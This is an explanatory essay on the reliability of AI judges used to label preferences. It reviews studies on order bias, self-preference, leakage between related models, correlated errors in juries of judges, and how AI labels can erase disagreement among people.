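A judge that compares two answers may change its verdict when the answers swap places. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using 419 pairs from LLMBar, a test designed to mislead judges. Swapping the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters), but only 11.7% to 14.7% for the stronger MiniMax M2 models. The effect of meaningless padding fell more, from 54.7% for the Qwen3 model to about 13% for the MiniMax models.

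Of the eight judges tested, the more accurate ones were much less sensitive to order. But newer versions weren't reliably better. The most recent MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed, and no MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it.

Order effects are among the easier flaws to deal with. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, as Google did in 2023, removes most of the harm. This doubles the compute needed for labeling, but labeling takes little compute to begin with.

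Self-preference is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers often are better. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared the verdicts of eight models with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

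Random mistakes by the voters could produce much of this gap. GPT-4's answers won about 88% of these votes. If one vote in ten was a mistake, GPT-4's answer would have been better in about 97% of the pairs, and most of the votes against it would have been errors. A perfect judge would agree with only 22% of the votes against GPT-4, and its bias score would be 0.78, higher than GPT-4's 0.52. GPT-4's score therefore doesn't prove that it favoured itself.

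Wataoka and colleagues' other, more informative experiment used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If a model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. Four of six open models preferred unsurprising answers more strongly than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. In later tests with Llama models, judges were also more sensitive to perplexity than people were. A model's own writing is usually unsurprising to it, so a preference for unsurprising text would look like self-preference, and would also lead a judge to favour text from similar models.

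The problem seems to persist in current models. The research group Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Favouritism may not be the only reason. The models also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, so they may not notice when the human version handles those findings better, and hiding the author's identity would not help with that.

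### Favouring related models

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a judge assesses a student that learned from a model related to the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts and trained a separate student on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students.

The leakage score measures how much higher a judge rates its own student than another judge does. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 10 points, or 20%, above it. The score is the average of this percentage excess across the two judges, each rating its own student.

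With Mistral 7B as the student and GPT and Gemini models as the judges, the score fell as the relationship became more distant:

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Different series from one company, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

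The judges mostly couldn't recognise their own students' answers when asked. But a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written 82.4% of the answers, so the students had picked up something distinctive. Rewriting the answers in a different style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The result most relevant to RLAIF is that the score was only 5.2% when the students learned from each judge's comparisons by DPO instead of copying its answers. Students evidently pick up less of a judge's style from preference labels than from full answers, but they may still pick up enough to matter if the same judge later decides whether training has worked.

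The score doesn't measure a preference that both judges share. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which could mean that neither favours its own student, or that both favour the same style. The main experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't show which judges were closest to people's preferences.

Reward models react to familiar styles too. Fein and colleagues found that reward models scored answers higher or lower depending on how typical they were of a particular language model. The effect was weak on average, but for some language models it accounted for 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of answers.

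A judge can also favour a similar model because both make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

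### What disappears when judges agree

AI judges agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), Jin, Shen and colleagues had three PhD students and six models label the same 300 pairs of answers to Chinese prompts. Any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs, and any two models on 90% to 96%. The students could also call a tie, which may have lowered their agreement somewhat.

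Jin and colleagues treat this as a sign that the AI labels are reliable, but high agreement is possible at very different levels of accuracy. Two judges agree 93% of the time if each is right just over 96% of the time and their errors are independent, or if each is right only 80% of the time and five in six of each judge's mistakes are on examples the other also gets wrong.

Many comparisons have no right answer. Suppose 100 people each label the same pair of replies, and 60 prefer the brief one while 40 prefer the warm one. An AI judge with the majority's preference might choose the brief reply all 100 times, and the labels would no longer show that 40 people disagreed. A soft label of 0.6 would record the split, but an AI judge's probability reflects the model's own uncertainty and may not match how people are divided.

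RLHF doesn't serve the 40 people well either, because policy training can turn a 60% preference into an almost certain choice. But the human dataset still contains their votes, so a developer could train a separate reward model for them or let the user choose a style. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which models that preserve each annotator's perspective did better on subjective tasks than models trained on the majority vote.

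Human datasets already leave out many people. The same review cites findings that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people, and that annotators' beliefs affect what they label as toxic. An AI judge could narrow the range of views further. In the *TaP* experiment, the six models agreed with one student about 87% of the time on average and with another about 78%. The second student may have been careless or had different taste, and with human labels someone could at least ask which.

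*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with a much larger group of people, the users of Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. The researchers collected 1.17 million answers from these sites and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They then had four models rank real answers to the same question. The correlation between a model's rankings and the users' would be 1 if they matched exactly and 0 if they were unrelated. It was 0.18 for Claude, 0.00 for Llama, −0.08 for DeepSeek and −0.13 for ChatGPT.

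When the researchers asked models to write answers that would be more popular, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, the more popular ones tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable expression and slightly less explicit logic.

Votes are a poor substitute for preference labels. They depend on when an answer appeared and who saw it, and a funny answer can get more votes than a correct one. But a simple predictor trained on users' votes, using only features of the text, reached a correlation of 0.36, so the text contained information about popularity that the judges missed or valued differently.

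A test in which 100 annotators compared real answers with ordinary AI answers complicates the result. They said they would rather endorse the AI answer in 60.4% of the pairs, although they thought the real answer seemed more human 93.3% of the time. People comparing answers side by side apparently reward some of the same qualities as an AI judge does. A developer who replaces those annotators with a model may lose little, but the annotators and the model may both fail to reflect what people respond to when reading for themselves.

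### Why several judges make the same mistakes

A vote among several judges can correct for one judge's odd preferences, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure of similarity.

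Mistakes in the answer key could exaggerate this trend. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger part of a strong model's apparent mistakes. Still, shared errors clearly affect judging. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, because errors they shared with the judge counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

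A vote of three shows how much common errors matter. Suppose each judge is wrong about 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two judges are wrong or when all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

The vote therefore almost halves the error rate. Now suppose that on a share ρ of the pairs, all three judges think alike and give a single verdict, which is wrong 20% of the time. On the rest, they decide independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then exactly ρ, and the majority is wrong at a rate of

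0.2ρ + 0.104(1 − ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Majority is wrong | A unanimous verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.26 | 12.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.36 | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.70 | 17.1% | 16.6% |

The last column matters to a developer who trusts a label when all the judges agree. A unanimous verdict is almost always right when the judges are independent, but hardly more reliable than an ordinary majority when the correlation is 0.7.

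A correlation of about 0.7 is realistic when the three votes come from one model. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly and found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on LLMBar. With the smallest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This judge was wrong more often than right, so it is a poor test of voting, and three independent votes at that accuracy would have done slightly worse than one. The results across all the juries are stronger evidence, because calculations that assumed independent errors typically missed the true accuracy by about 8 points on LLMBar, while those that allowed for the correlation missed by less than one.

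Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might hope. Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also fell short of what independent errors would give. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at pairs of models that each decided whether a claim was true. The chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

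where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. If both rates are 20%, two independent models both accept 4% of the false claims, and two models with a correlation of 0.5 both accept 12%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, partly by reading their verdicts from their internal activations. With one method of reading the activations, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family. Likewise, in the three-judge example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the majority's error rate from 13.9% to 12.9%, but lowering each judge's error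 rate from 20% to 15% cuts it to 9.3%.

Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. If two models both accept the claim that 61 is less than 72 and also the opposite claim, they share an error. When Gorbett and colleagues looked at what the models wrote and corrected for a habit of answering yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions like this one were enough to prove that at least 11% of those claims were false. They can't reveal cases where both models get both claims backwards, because those answers are consistent.

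Larger panels have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who estimated that nine leading judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. A mixed panel should still dilute self-preference, since each judge favours a different model, but it won't remove a shared bias toward long or confident answers.

### Tired raters and repeatable tests

A comparison of AI labels with human ones should account for human fatigue and carelessness. A rater at the end of a shift may skim a long answer, and some of the chatbot users who label answers click at random. AI judges don't tire, and the *TaP* results suggest that this helps. Two of the three students agreed with each of the six models more often than with either of the other students.

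Human errors may also be less random than usually assumed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful work shifts raters' preferences in the same direction, perhaps towards answers that offer immediate emotional reassurance. Suppose a third of the labels come from raters under strain, who choose the more reassuring of two equally good answers 70% of the time, while the other raters choose it half the time. The more reassuring answer then wins 57% of the comparisons, and hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't change that figure. The idea is plausible but untested. The paper describes how to look for the effect but reports no measurements, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers.

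An AI judge's systematic errors are at least easier to study than a person's. A developer can show the judge the same pair of answers again with their order swapped, one answer padded, or a hedge removed, and it won't remember the first version as a person would. The developer can repeat this over thousands of pairs in an afternoon.
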